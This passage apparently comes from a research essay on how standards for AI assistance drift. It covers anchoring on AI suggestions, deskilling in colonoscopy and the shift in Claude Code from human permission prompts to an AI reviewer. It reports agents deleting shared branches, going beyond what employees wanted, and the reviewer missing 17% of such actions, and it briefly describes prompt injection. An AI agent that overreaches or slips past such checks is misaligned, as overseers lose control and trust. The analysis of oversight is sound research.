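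She also has to be able to see the faults. NASA's engineers could inspect the hardware after a flight, but an editor may never learn that a reference was invented or that a model changed the meaning of a paragraph, so for much AI assistance the absence of visible harm may only mean that nobody checked.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applies Vaughan's idea to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. He argues that companies increasingly let the output of language models trigger consequential actions, although they know that it is unreliable. Mostly nothing bad happens, and over time they become less careful or skip human review because "it worked last time". His main worry is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read. Willison (2025), in a post of the same title about Rehberger's essay, wonders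 whether anyone will care about prompt injection until it causes economic harm that makes headlines.

Barkett and colleagues apply the idea to whole companies. They describe false assurance from past success, pressure to release products, safety findings that never reach decision-makers, and overseers who lose their independence. They compare AI companies that write and enforce their own safety policies with Boeing, whose employees did much of the 737 MAX certification work that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee. If they are right, a company can complete every safety check and still become less safe, because the standards for passing have loosened.

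The comparison is reasonable, but they haven't measured a standard at an AI company before and after a run of successes. They chose their disasters, which also include Three Mile Island, because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that such cases show how the process works but not how often it ends in failure. Organisations that take similar shortcuts and avoid disaster are rarely investigated in such detail.

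The nearest example in AI assistance is Bonzini's argument at QEMU that other projects had accepted AI-assisted code without serious legal trouble. He was reasoning from an absence of harm, but on a public mailing list where anybody could reply that lawsuits take years. Vaughan's process is more dangerous when nobody states the inference.

### Newcomers who take the present as normal

A group's standard can move even if no member changes their mind. In a one-page essay in 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described what he called shifting baseline syndrome. Each generation of fisheries researchers took the stocks they knew at the start of their careers as normal and measured any decline from there. As older colleagues retired, the profession forgot how many fish there had once been.

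*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* brings together later studies of how different generations see the environment. In one, the proportion of Alaskans who perceived worsening water quality and supply was over 70% lower among younger generations than older ones. In another, the youngest Italian fishers identified over 80% fewer depleted seabed species than the oldest. Other studies found almost no difference. The researchers acknowledge that faulty memory may explain part of the pattern, since the evidence relies on what older people remember.

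Universities replace their members much faster than fisheries do. *Three Years with Classroom AI in Introductory Programming* (2026) followed three successive groups of students on one course. The share who reported actively using generative AI rose from 36.8% in 2023 to 63.9% in 2024 and 91.7% in 2025. A student who took the course in 2025 therefore joined a class where almost everyone used it.

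Student turnover could explain some of the change in HEPI's surveys. If degrees last three years and year groups are equal in size, two-thirds of the students had been replaced between the first survey and the third. For turnover alone to raise acceptance of unedited AI text from 3% to 15%, about 21% of the new students would have to accept it while the rate among the remaining students stayed at 3%. That is possible, but HEPI would need to publish the answers by year of study to show it.

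Turnover can't fully explain why people have become more familiar with AI tools. *From Novelty to Normalisation* (2026), which surveyed a university in three waves between 2024 and 2026, found that teaching and other staff had also become more familiar with them, and most staff don't leave within three years. Greater familiarity doesn't necessarily mean greater approval, though.

Newcomers may also inherit strict norms. *Generative AI Expands the Intellectual Reach of Course Based Undergraduate Research Experiences* (2026) describes students who arrived at a research course having heard about AI mainly as a way to cheat. One of them, Haruka, had seen it as "a potential threat to rigorous science". After a semester in which they were explicitly allowed to use AI, students commonly felt out of step with the wider academic view, which another student, Aisha, still described as very negative.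 Some may have exaggerated their change of heart, since they were describing it to people connected with the course. Still, these students had adopted their earlier courses' disapproval as readily as later students might adopt approval, and permission from one course was apparently enough to change their minds.

### Permission, imitation and enforcement

An essay assignment repeated over three years gives unusually direct evidence that permission affects practice. *Scaffolding GenAI Use in Ethical Essay Writing* (2026) reports on an introductory computing course that asked students each year whether they had used any generative AI tool to help improve their essay. In 2024 and 2025, students could choose whether to use AI, and about two-thirds said yes each year. In 2026, the course expected them to use it and built it into the steps of the assignment, and over 90% said yes.

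This is better evidence than most surveys offer, because use stayed flat for a year while chatbots improved and became more familiar, then rose when the rule changed. But part of the rise is automatic, since completing the assignment's AI step counted as using AI. The 2026 students were also different people from the earlier ones. And the evidence shows what students did, not whether their opinion of AI help changed.

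Without clear permission, people often look at what others do. A student who thinks that most of her class uses AI may conclude that it must be all right. In Bicchieri's terms, she has inferred a normative expectation from an empirical one. *Social Prevalence Is Rationally Integrated in Belief Updating*, an experiment on a related question, asked participants how likely dubious claims were to be true, such as that the earth is flat. After seeing how many of ten survey respondents believed each claim, participants judged it again and took the numbers into account.

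Treating ten people's agreement as evidence is sensible when they have made up their minds separately. If nine of them copied the first, their agreement is worth little more than one opinion, and this may well happen in a class where everyone uses AI because everyone else seems to. It also isn't obvious that a norm can be correct in the way a claim about the shape of the earth can. For AI, the evidence is mostly testimony, such as that of the painter whose group went from laughing at AI drawings to posting them. A university could test whether students make this inference by telling randomly chosen students how many of their classmates use AI and then asking what they think is acceptable.

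Weak enforcement can strengthen the effect. If people rarely see anyone penalised for breaking a rule, they will expect more of their peers to break it, and those who comply may start to feel like the only ones. This fits He and Bu's finding that AI-written text grew as fast in journals with an AI policy as in those without. The finding doesn't prove that the lack of penalties caused the growth, because He and Bu had no comparison with journals that reliably caught people breaking the rules.

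An institution that can't enforce its rule may drop it or replace it with a broader one that is easier to state. The Chinese journals that banned even AI polishing chose a broader rule, though they conceded that they couldn't reliably detect it. If an editor can identify AI text, a ban on all of it avoids arguments about whether a paragraph counts as polishing or drafting. Difficulty with enforcement can therefore make a stated rule either looser or stricter while practice keeps loosening.

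Sometimes a rule stays in place but the category it covers changes. Steam's narrower disclosure form is a direct example from AI assistance, and Valve made that change on purpose. But when a software update turns a permitted spell-checker into a language model, the people who wrote the rule may not know that the category has changed.

### What tightens the line

The simplest force in the other direction is that somebody has to read the work. An example with invented figures shows how a software project can receive more good contributions and still end up worse off. Assume that reviewing a patch takes an hour and that a good patch saves the project four hours. At first, 10 patches arrive each month and 4 are good, so reviewers spend 10 hours and the project saves 16. Then AI makes patches easy to write, and 100 arrive each month, of which 10 are good. Reviewers now spend 100 hours to save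 the project 40.

The project could ban AI-written patches, which works if the ban keeps away many more bad patches than good ones. It could also make each patch quicker to review, as Bonzini tried to do with his 20-line limit on AI-written bug fixes. The project could do either without anyone thinking that AI help is dishonest. If the tools improved until most patches were good, a ban would keep away more good patches than bad ones, and the project would have reason to allow them.

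A flood of poor work also harms writers who didn't contribute to it. An editor who has read dozens of bad AI-written essays may decide she no longer has time to look for the good ones, and reject anything with a similar style. *The New Atlantis*, for example, now presumes that prose that reads like AI came from AI. This is the opposite of what Levari's result would predict, which is that an editor grows more tolerant as AI prose becomes common. But his participants could classify a dot effortlessly in half a second, while an editor may have to read a 4,000-word essay to judge it.

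LessWrong's moderators also wanted readers to be able to assume that a person thinks what a post says, a reason for restricting AI text that would remain even if its quality improved. Undisclosed AI text weakens that assumption for every post, including those people wrote themselves. An honest author therefore has a reason to support a stricter rule even though it restricts her, because it restores her readers' confidence. This concern should matter less for code, which people can at least test.

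Nobody has isolated any of these forces in an experiment. The evidence is mostly the reasons editors, moderators and maintainers gave, and people sometimes choose a rule first and a reason afterwards. In some cases the timing supports the stated reasons. QEMU's developers, for example, complained about a real and sudden rise in AI-generated bug reports. Elsewhere, it is harder to tell how much of the tightening came from such problems and how much from a dislike of AI that people would have had anyway.

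### When each side should win

Much seems to depend on who is harmed when the line is too lax. A student who accepts unedited AI text saves an evening of work, and any harm comes later or falls on someone who trusts her degree. A moderator who accepts it has more to read and gets more complaints. Lines are therefore likely to loosen where the people who draw them benefit from AI help, and tighten where they have to deal with the results.

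Most of the cases fit this account. Valve earns money from the games it sells and narrowed its disclosure rule, while World Press Photo loses little by turning pictures away and kept its ban. News audiences gain almost nothing when a newsroom saves time, and they didn't relax their standard. The Linux maintainers fit less well, since they have to review the patches and still agreed to drop the AI tag. But they also write patches, and some of them, including Torvalds, use AI to do so. The account doesn't predict much when the same people get both the benefit and the burden.

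An explanation is also easy to fit to known cases, so predicting new ones would be a fairer test. If the account is right, journals whose referees use AI to write their reports should relax their rules for authors sooner than other journals.

The forces that loosen norms and those that tighten them probably also work at different speeds. Comparison, imitation and turnover act gradually, on every case or every new member, without any formal decision. Tightening usually happens only when someone with authority is dissatisfied enough to write a rule. We might therefore expect long periods of slow loosening interrupted by sudden restrictions, as at LessWrong, where enforcement against established users had lapsed before the moderators tightened it. Surveys taken just before and just after such a restriction would give opposite impressions of the trend.

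People who approve AI output work in conditions that favour looser standards. Approving takes a second, while checking may take an hour. Most of the output is fine, and when it isn't, the harm may appear weeks later in somebody else's work. For their standards to tighten again, they would have to hear about the failure and learn that they had approved the faulty output.

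## How seeing an AI verdict changes human judgment

A person's judgment can also shift within seconds if she sees an AI's verdict before giving her own. This is an example of anchoring, in which a suggestion pulls later judgments toward it. Much human oversight of AI invites anchoring by having people check the AI's verdicts, which looks quicker than having them judge from scratch. The checked verdicts then count as human judgments, even if the checkers would have judged differently on their own.

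### Labelling with suggestions

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* with 410 crowdworkers, who made more than 7,000 annotations. In the main experiment, the workers read 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about health and Covid-19 vaccines. They marked which of 20 themes each excerpt contained, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends. Five people labelled each excerpt, and the researchers counted a theme as present if at least three marked it.

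A control group worked unaided. The other workers saw the themes GPT-4 had chosen for the same excerpt, either in a list headed "Suggested tags", in a list headed "Suggested tags from AI", or already highlighted on the form. The researchers also tried the plain list with Meta's Llama 3.1 and with a set of conversations from Boston.

Workers took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 seconds without them, though they also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Workers who saw the suggestions felt more confident in their answers and surer that they had understood the task, but they failed test questions with clear answers about as often as the control group.

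Unaided workers marked only 40% of the themes that GPT-4 suggested, while workers who saw the suggestions marked 81% to 87%, depending on the format. So workers accepted roughly 70% to 80% of the suggestions that an unaided group would have left out. Telling them that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference.

The count for one theme, "basing decisions on data", rose from 4 excerpts to 19. A health department using the unaided labels would conclude that people in these conversations rarely gave this reason for their vaccine decisions. With the checked labels, the reason would look as common as wanting to get back to normal.

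The suggestions also made the workers agree more. All five workers marked a theme GPT-4 had suggested 38% of the time when its answers were already highlighted, compared with 8% for unaided workers. Researchers usually treat such agreement as a sign that labels are reliable, but here all five workers had seen the same suggestion.

#### A better score for the same model

Developers often score a model by comparing its labels with human ones, using a measure called F1. It combines precision, the share of the model's labels that people also gave, with recall, the share of people's labels that the model also gave:

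F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. Suppose people find a theme in 10 excerpts, a model finds it in 20, and they agree on 6. Precision is 6/20, or 0.3, recall is 6/10, or 0.6, and F1 is 0.4. Now suppose people see the model's labels first, and label the same 10 excerpts plus 8 more that the model labeled. Of their 18 labels, 14 match the model's. Precision is now 0.7, recall is 0.78 and F1 is 0.74, although the model's labels haven't changed.

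In the experiment, GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels that people had made with its suggestions. Llama's likewise rose from 0.44 to 0.79. GPT-4's largest rise, from 0.20 to 0.76, was for a theme about health education and support from community organisations. Unaided workers had found that theme in only 13 excerpts, so the size of that rise is uncertain. However, GPT-4's score rose for 19 of the 20 themes. The exception, discussion of life after the pandemic, had started at 0.81, so there was little disagreement for the suggestions to remove.

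GPT-4 would therefore seem a much better judge when scored against the checked labels than when scored against labels people made unaided. Having five people check each excerpt doesn't prevent this, because people who have seen the same suggestion tend to make the same mistakes.

### Experts move too

Crowdworkers may defer because they know little about the subject. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to label each paragraph of interviews about AI policy in India, choosing from 20 topics. Each expert labelled one transcript alone and corrected GPT-4's labels on another. Their agreement with GPT-4 averaged 43.9% when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions.

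These figures are values of Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100% is perfect agreement. GPT-4 had not changed, but about 49% of the disagreement vanished:

(71.5 − 43.9) / (100 − 43.9) = 27.6 / 56.1 ≈ 0.49

Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts sped up, from 96 words per minute to 225, excluding one expert who was interrupted. The change in their agreement with GPT-4 varied a lot. One expert agreed with it 29% of the time alone and 84% with suggestions, while another went only from 60% to 62% despite working nearly four times as fast. Each expert had a different transcript in each condition, so it isn't clear how much of this variation came from the person and how much from the text. Agreement rose for all four experts, but four are too few to show how large the effect is among experts generally.

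In an earlier stage of the study, two experts drew up lists of topics from scratch and two started from GPT-4's list. The second pair mostly merged or deleted GPT-4's topics and added few of their own. The final list of 20 topics, which all four experts agreed on, included five that GPT-4 had missed. One was policing and surveillance, a topic the experts defended adamantly. Missing topics are harder for a reviewer to catch than wrong ones because nothing on the page draws attention to them.

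*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how much an AI's estimate influenced pathology experts, who judged the share of tumour cells in tissue first alone and then with the AI's figure. The measure, weight of advice, is the change in the expert's estimate divided by the gap between the expert's first estimate and the AI's. An expert who first says 40%, sees 60% from the AI and settles on 50% has a weight of 0.5. The average was 0.51, and the AI's influence was stronger under time pressure.

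Moving halfway toward the AI's estimate may be reasonable. If the expert and the AI are equally accurate and tend to make different errors, the average of their estimates will usually be more accurate than either one. A weight of 0.51 measures how much the AI influenced the expert, but we would need the true share of tumour cells to know whether that influence improved the estimate.

### Rubber-stamping

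Rubber-stamping means approving an AI's output or verdict without checking it. An anchored reviewer does check, but the AI's suggestion affects what she sees or how she settles a doubtful case. Either way the AI's label stays, so the finished labels look the same. The difference matters when trying to improve the review, because extra time should help a reviewer who skips the check but may do little for an anchored one.

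Schroeder's crowdworkers were probably anchored more than they were rubber-stamping, since they spent at least as long on each excerpt as the control group. It is harder to tell which was true of Choi's experts. Speed alone is poor evidence of rubber-stamping, because the expert who sped up the most agreed with GPT-4 hardly more than before, and having the topics already filled in saves even a careful reader time.

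Dietz and colleagues describe how people can check less carefully as they tire of a repetitive task, until they agree with the AI out of trust. They suggest comparing labels that people checked with labels they made from scratch. This would show how much the AI's labels changed the result, but not whether anyone had read the items. Planting errors in the AI's labels would test that better.

#### Expecting a good model

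How carefully people check an AI probably depends on how good they think it is, and that belief may come from an advertisement. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each worked with one of six models from the GPT and Claude families. Each person first saw a page describing the model they would use. The description was accurate for a third of them, described a better model for another third, and described a worse one for the rest. Everyone then used the model to make an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms.

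People who had read the flattering description initially rated their model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 among those who had read the unflattering one. Using the model narrowed this gap but didn't close it. The quality of their finished work did not predict how their opinion changed. Their opinion improved when the model met their expectations and when they felt more confident working with it. The quality of the work depended on which model they had actually used.

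GPT-5 scored the finished work, but human raters checked a sample and agreed with GPT-5 about as well as they agreed with each other. Funny acronyms are hard to score reliably, and noisy scores would make any link between quality and opinion look weaker. People's expectations also affected how they worked. In the acronym task, people who thought they had a better model submitted text about twice as close to the model's wording as those who thought they had a worse one.

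Satisfaction ratings are therefore a poor way to track standards over time. If advertising leads people to expect more from AI, the same model could get lower ratings next year, and someone might wrongly conclude that the model had declined or that people were judging its work more strictly.

### When the AI is switched off

A person who follows an AI's suggestions may return to her own standard when the suggestions stop. Her standard has shifted only if she judges differently without them than she did before, and the shift is lasting only if she still does so on another day.

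Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested what happens immediately afterwards. Participants looked at simulated tissue samples made of dark and light cells and decided whether each showed a fictitious disease. For half the participants, a sample was diseased if it had more dark cells than light, and for the other half the rule was reversed. Some also saw a label from a supposed AI, which was correct on 50 of the 60 samples. It was wrong on all ten samples with 40% dark cells, labelling them diseased under the first rule and healthy under the reversed rule.

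In the first experiment, with 169 students, people who saw the AI's labels misjudged 2.21 of these ten samples on average, compared with 0.69 in the unaided group. Two online experiments then switched the AI off partway through. This table gives the share of the 40% samples that people misjudged:

| Experiment and group | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| Second, AI then no AI (100 people) | 35% | 18% |
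| Second, no AI throughout (99 people) | 6% | 5% |
| Third, AI then no AI (98 people) | 37% | 33% |
| Third, no AI then AI (99 people) | 7% | 37% |

People who had used the AI kept making its mistake after it was removed. In the third experiment, people who had practised alone and done very well made the mistake just as often once the AI was switched on, so knowing how to do the task didn't protect them. Noticing the AI's errors didn't fully protect them either, since about 81% of participants in that experiment said they had detected errors in its recommendations.

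A reviewer might lose sensitivity, the ability to tell diseased samples from healthy ones, or her criterion might shift, so that a sample needs fewer dark cells before she calls it diseased. The pattern of errors helps to distinguish the two. In the third experiment, after the AI was turned off, people misjudged 33% of the samples with 40% dark cells but only 1% of those with 60%, which are just as close to the boundary. This difference suggests that their criterion had shifted. They also tended to classify evenly split samples the way the AI had classified the 40% ones, though they had never seen its verdict on an even split.

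Vicente and Matute suggest that participants either learned a new rule from the AI or needed time to readjust to doing the task themselves. If they only needed time, their errors should have faded as they worked alone. In the third experiment, errors did not fall significantly between the first and second halves of the unaided part, which favours the explanation that participants learned a new rule. Participants also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Many probably ignored the AI's mistake altogether, while others copied it nearly every time.

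#### A follow-up with warnings

The same researchers later repeated the task with 198 participants and warned some of them that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes (*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute, 2026). The warned participants misjudged about 17% of the critical samples while the AI was on and 14% after it was turned off. Those who got no warning misjudged about 30% and 28%.

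A third experiment, with 243 people, added a group that never used the AI. Over the whole task, warned participants who used the AI still made more errors than people who worked alone. An experiment with 175 students gave weaker results. Telling the students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong reduced errors while the AI was on, but after it was turned off, the difference between groups was not statistically significant.

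The follow-up makes the basic effect more believable, though it comes from the laboratory that first reported it. Vicente and Matute wrote in 2023 that biased recommendations can influence behaviour "in the long term", but this goes well beyond their data. Participants began the unaided part right after the assisted one, and the whole task took about 13 or 14 minutes in the later online experiments. They also got no feedback after the practice round, whereas a doctor would sometimes learn that a diagnosis had been wrong.

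#### Confidence and repeated contact

People may also adopt an AI's level of confidence and keep it. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence the AI expressed. Those who had worked with a highly confident AI remained more confident after they stopped working with it. Immediate feedback on their answers reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. An overconfident reviewer may see less need for a second opinion, which could make other errors harder to catch.

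Repeated contact with an AI seems to strengthen its influence. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants in which people who repeatedly interacted with biased AI systems became more biased themselves. The effect was stronger than in interactions between people, and it appeared across several kinds of judgment and algorithm, including a widely used image generator.

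They point out that AI judgments tend to be less noisy than human ones, which may help to explain the difference. It is much easier to pick up a bias from an AI that is always too lenient in the same kind of case than from a colleague who is sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient. Vicente and Matute's simulated AI was perfectly consistent in its mistake.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

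The best-known evidence on a longer timescale comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI that marks suspicious growths (polyps) on the screen. The centres then switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

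The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before doctors began using the AI with 648 that doctors did without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

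The patients in the later group were slightly younger and more often male, but the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, from 0.062 to 0.063, so the doctors may have been missing mainly less serious growths. However, advanced adenomas are too rare for a study of this size to confirm this.

#### Replies to the Polish study

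Doctors were not randomly assigned to work with AI for three months, so something else may have changed at the same time. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the AI was introduced, from 795 to 1,382 including those that used it. Doctors might find fewer adenomas simply because they are busier.

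In a published letter, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted the study's finding but not the usual interpretation of it. They think doctors may spend less effort on spotting polyps and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills doctors need when the AI fails. Two other correspondents, Levartovsky and Kopylov, were more worried. They cited eye-tracking research in which doctors' eyes moved less when an AI was marking polyps, and suggested that the doctors were waiting for its marks.

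Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that proper trials should come next. They added that if using AI makes doctors perform worse without it, existing trials that compare the same doctors with and without AI will exaggerate its benefit. Similarly, an AI judge's lead over human reviewers grows when the reviewers lose practice.

#### A trial in Norway

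A later trial did not find a decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, which differs from the measure used in the Polish study, on which Mori also worked.

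| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors were no better after using the AI than before, and the experienced doctors were not significantly worse.

The Norwegian results are not quite a failed replication of the Polish finding. They leave out polyps under 5 mm, which may be the easiest to miss. The AI also didn't help the experienced doctors, so they may never have come to rely on it. The confidence interval for this group includes a fall of about five percentage points, close to the six reported in Poland. But Pedersen's trial had three phases planned in advance, followed more patients and ran for much longer, so the Polish result now looks less secure than the headlines suggested. *Augmentation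 or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

Neither colonoscopy study measured a change in standards. A doctor who misses a polyp because she has stopped searching carefully still agrees that she should have removed it. There is plenty of evidence that AI verdicts change people's judgments on the spot, and some evidence, mostly from one laboratory, that the criterion stays shifted for several minutes. None of these studies tested for a lasting shift by having people judge the same items again, without the AI, weeks or months later.

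### When following the AI is learning

If the AI is the better judge, much of this shift towards its verdicts could be learning, as when a trainee comes to agree with a consultant. Calling it bias assumes that the person was right to begin with. Schroeder's crowdworkers, for example, often disagreed with each other, so their unaided labels are an imperfect standard, and GPT-4 may have noticed themes they overlooked.

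Colonoscopy offers some evidence that moving towards an AI's verdict can improve doctors' judgment. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports a Danish trial with 795 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of patients with AI and 46.6% without it. An adenoma is a real growth that a laboratory can identify, so moving towards the AI's verdict helped these doctors find more of them.

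That is evidence that the AI helps, though, and people have learned from it only if some of the improvement remains when they stop using it. Norway's inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the AI but showed no clear benefit afterwards. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, however, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who had trained with AI scored higher on quality measures in their later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could easily explain the result.

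In Vicente and Matute's experiments, people moved towards a worse judge. The simulated AI was right about 83% of the time, and unaided participants in the first experiment were right about 98% of the time. Deferring was a mistake, and we know this only because the number of dark cells settles the matter. Other tasks differ in how far anything could settle them:

| Task | What could show who is right |
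|---|---|
| Classifying simulated tissue | A count of the cells |
| Finding adenomas | Laboratory tests of what doctors remove, and repeat examinations for what they miss |
| Finding planted faults in code | The list of planted faults |
| Finding themes in a conversation | Partly the speakers' own explanations |
| Judging a moral dilemma | Nothing that everyone accepts |
| Deciding how much AI help is acceptable | Nothing apart from the reasons people give |

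Some mistakes are clear even in a subjective task. GPT-4 proposed the topic "gender studies" for passages that Choi's experts thought were about gender issues, and the experts could explain the difference. Agreement between models is less helpful for judging whether labels are right. In Schroeder's experiment, GPT-4's and Llama's labels matched each other (F1 of 0.62) better than either matched the unaided crowd's. Both models might have found themes that people missed, or similar training might have given them the same odd idea of what a theme means.

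The reply that people are learning from the AI is hard to test for moral questions. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) compared how far people's moral judgments conformed to those of other people, an AI, or an AI that gave reasons. Conformity to the AI that gave reasons did not differ significantly from conformity to people, and participants tended to see that AI as unbiased and "ethically literate". A good argument should change people's minds whatever its source, but if participants were persuaded because they thought a machine must be neutral, they accepted its authority without weighing its reasons.

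The reply also has a limit when the AI is the better judge, because an overseer is useful partly for making different mistakes. Suppose an AI misses 10% of the faults in a program and a human reviewer working alone misses 20%. If their misses are unrelated and either one can stop the program, only 2% of faults get past both (0.1 × 0.2). Suppose the reviewer then learns to judge exactly as the AI does. She now misses only 10% of faults, but they are the same ones the AI misses, so 10% get past both, five times as many as before.

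## From human approval to AI approval of coding agents' actions

Anthropic's Claude Code is a coding agent, a program in which an AI model writes software by editing files and running commands itself. Until August 2026, it asked the user by default before taking most of these actions. Now a second AI model usually decides whether to allow them. Anthropic has published usage figures from before the change, its reasons for the change, and an experiment comparing the AI check with human approval, so outsiders can follow this oversight norm more closely than they can most others.

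### What a permission prompt asks

According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code in Manual mode stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) or reach the network. The user sees the proposed action and can allow it, refuse it or tell the program to stop asking about commands of that kind.

Suppose a developer tells Claude Code to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a project. It proposes a command that would delete them from the server her whole team uses, though she may have meant only the copies on her own machine. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists a mistaken deletion like this among incidents inside the company. The developer has to work out what the command would do, then decide whether that is what she asked for. If she is paying attention, she can compare it with what she meant,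 which any other reviewer would have to infer.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about these decisions. Practitioners said they considered an action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and where it was running. They were more comfortable with limited, low-risk access than with destructive commands or sensitive data. It is unclear whether they can weigh all these factors when they face a hundred prompts a day.

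### What users did with the prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides the best early evidence. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all of Claude Code's actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between an instruction and the next stop), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

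Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users can refuse an action when asked to approve it, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic therefore advised against requiring people to approve every action, which it said would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". It thought what mattered was whether people could monitor the agent and intervene.

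But the interruptions are weak evidence that people were watching for danger. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, hanging or excessive (17%). Someone who stops the agent because it has misunderstood her design may still miss a command that deletes a database, and the command may finish before she has read it.

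The new and experienced users in the comparison by experience may also be different kinds of people. The auto-approval figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the report was averaging about five a day. These heavy users may have been keener on automatic approval from the start.

When Claude Code did ask for permission, users nearly always said yes. Anthropic put the approval rate at 93% in March 2026 and at 97% that August, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The rise could mean that people were checking less, but the two figures may cover different users, and newer models may have proposed fewer bad actions. Nor does a 97% rate prove that users approved requests without checking them, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

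Claude Code can propose a plan before it starts a task, and users rejected these plans much more often, 39% of the time. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* says that users usually most want a say in the overall strategy. This fits Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions in which people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. But a user may reject a plan just because she prefers another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users would notice a dangerous step.

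Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule letting the agent run some shell commands without asking, and that share was growing by roughly one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

Developers also report approving agents' actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often did this for at least one of seven types of action. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a concerning practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review,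 compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and they may well have understated how often they approve actions without close review.

### The change of default

Anthropic introduced auto mode as a preview on 24 March 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) called Claude Code's existing default "purposefully conservative". In auto mode, a second model reviews proposed actions in the user's place, except some that Anthropic considers low-risk, such as reading files or editing files inside the project folder.

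The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. A quick first stage either allows the action or passes it to a second stage, which reasons before deciding. If the second stage blocks the action, Claude usually looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

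In March, Anthropic reported that the check had missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what employees wanted, usually because it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping permissions altogether, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approved every action.

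On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, Hall (2026) reported in *PSA*. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. By 12 November, interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), though non-interactive sessions and those configured for US health-privacy law still started in Manual. Users can switch back, but many will probably keep the default.

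### The experiment with paid testers

For its main experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous.

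The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the automated check caught 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

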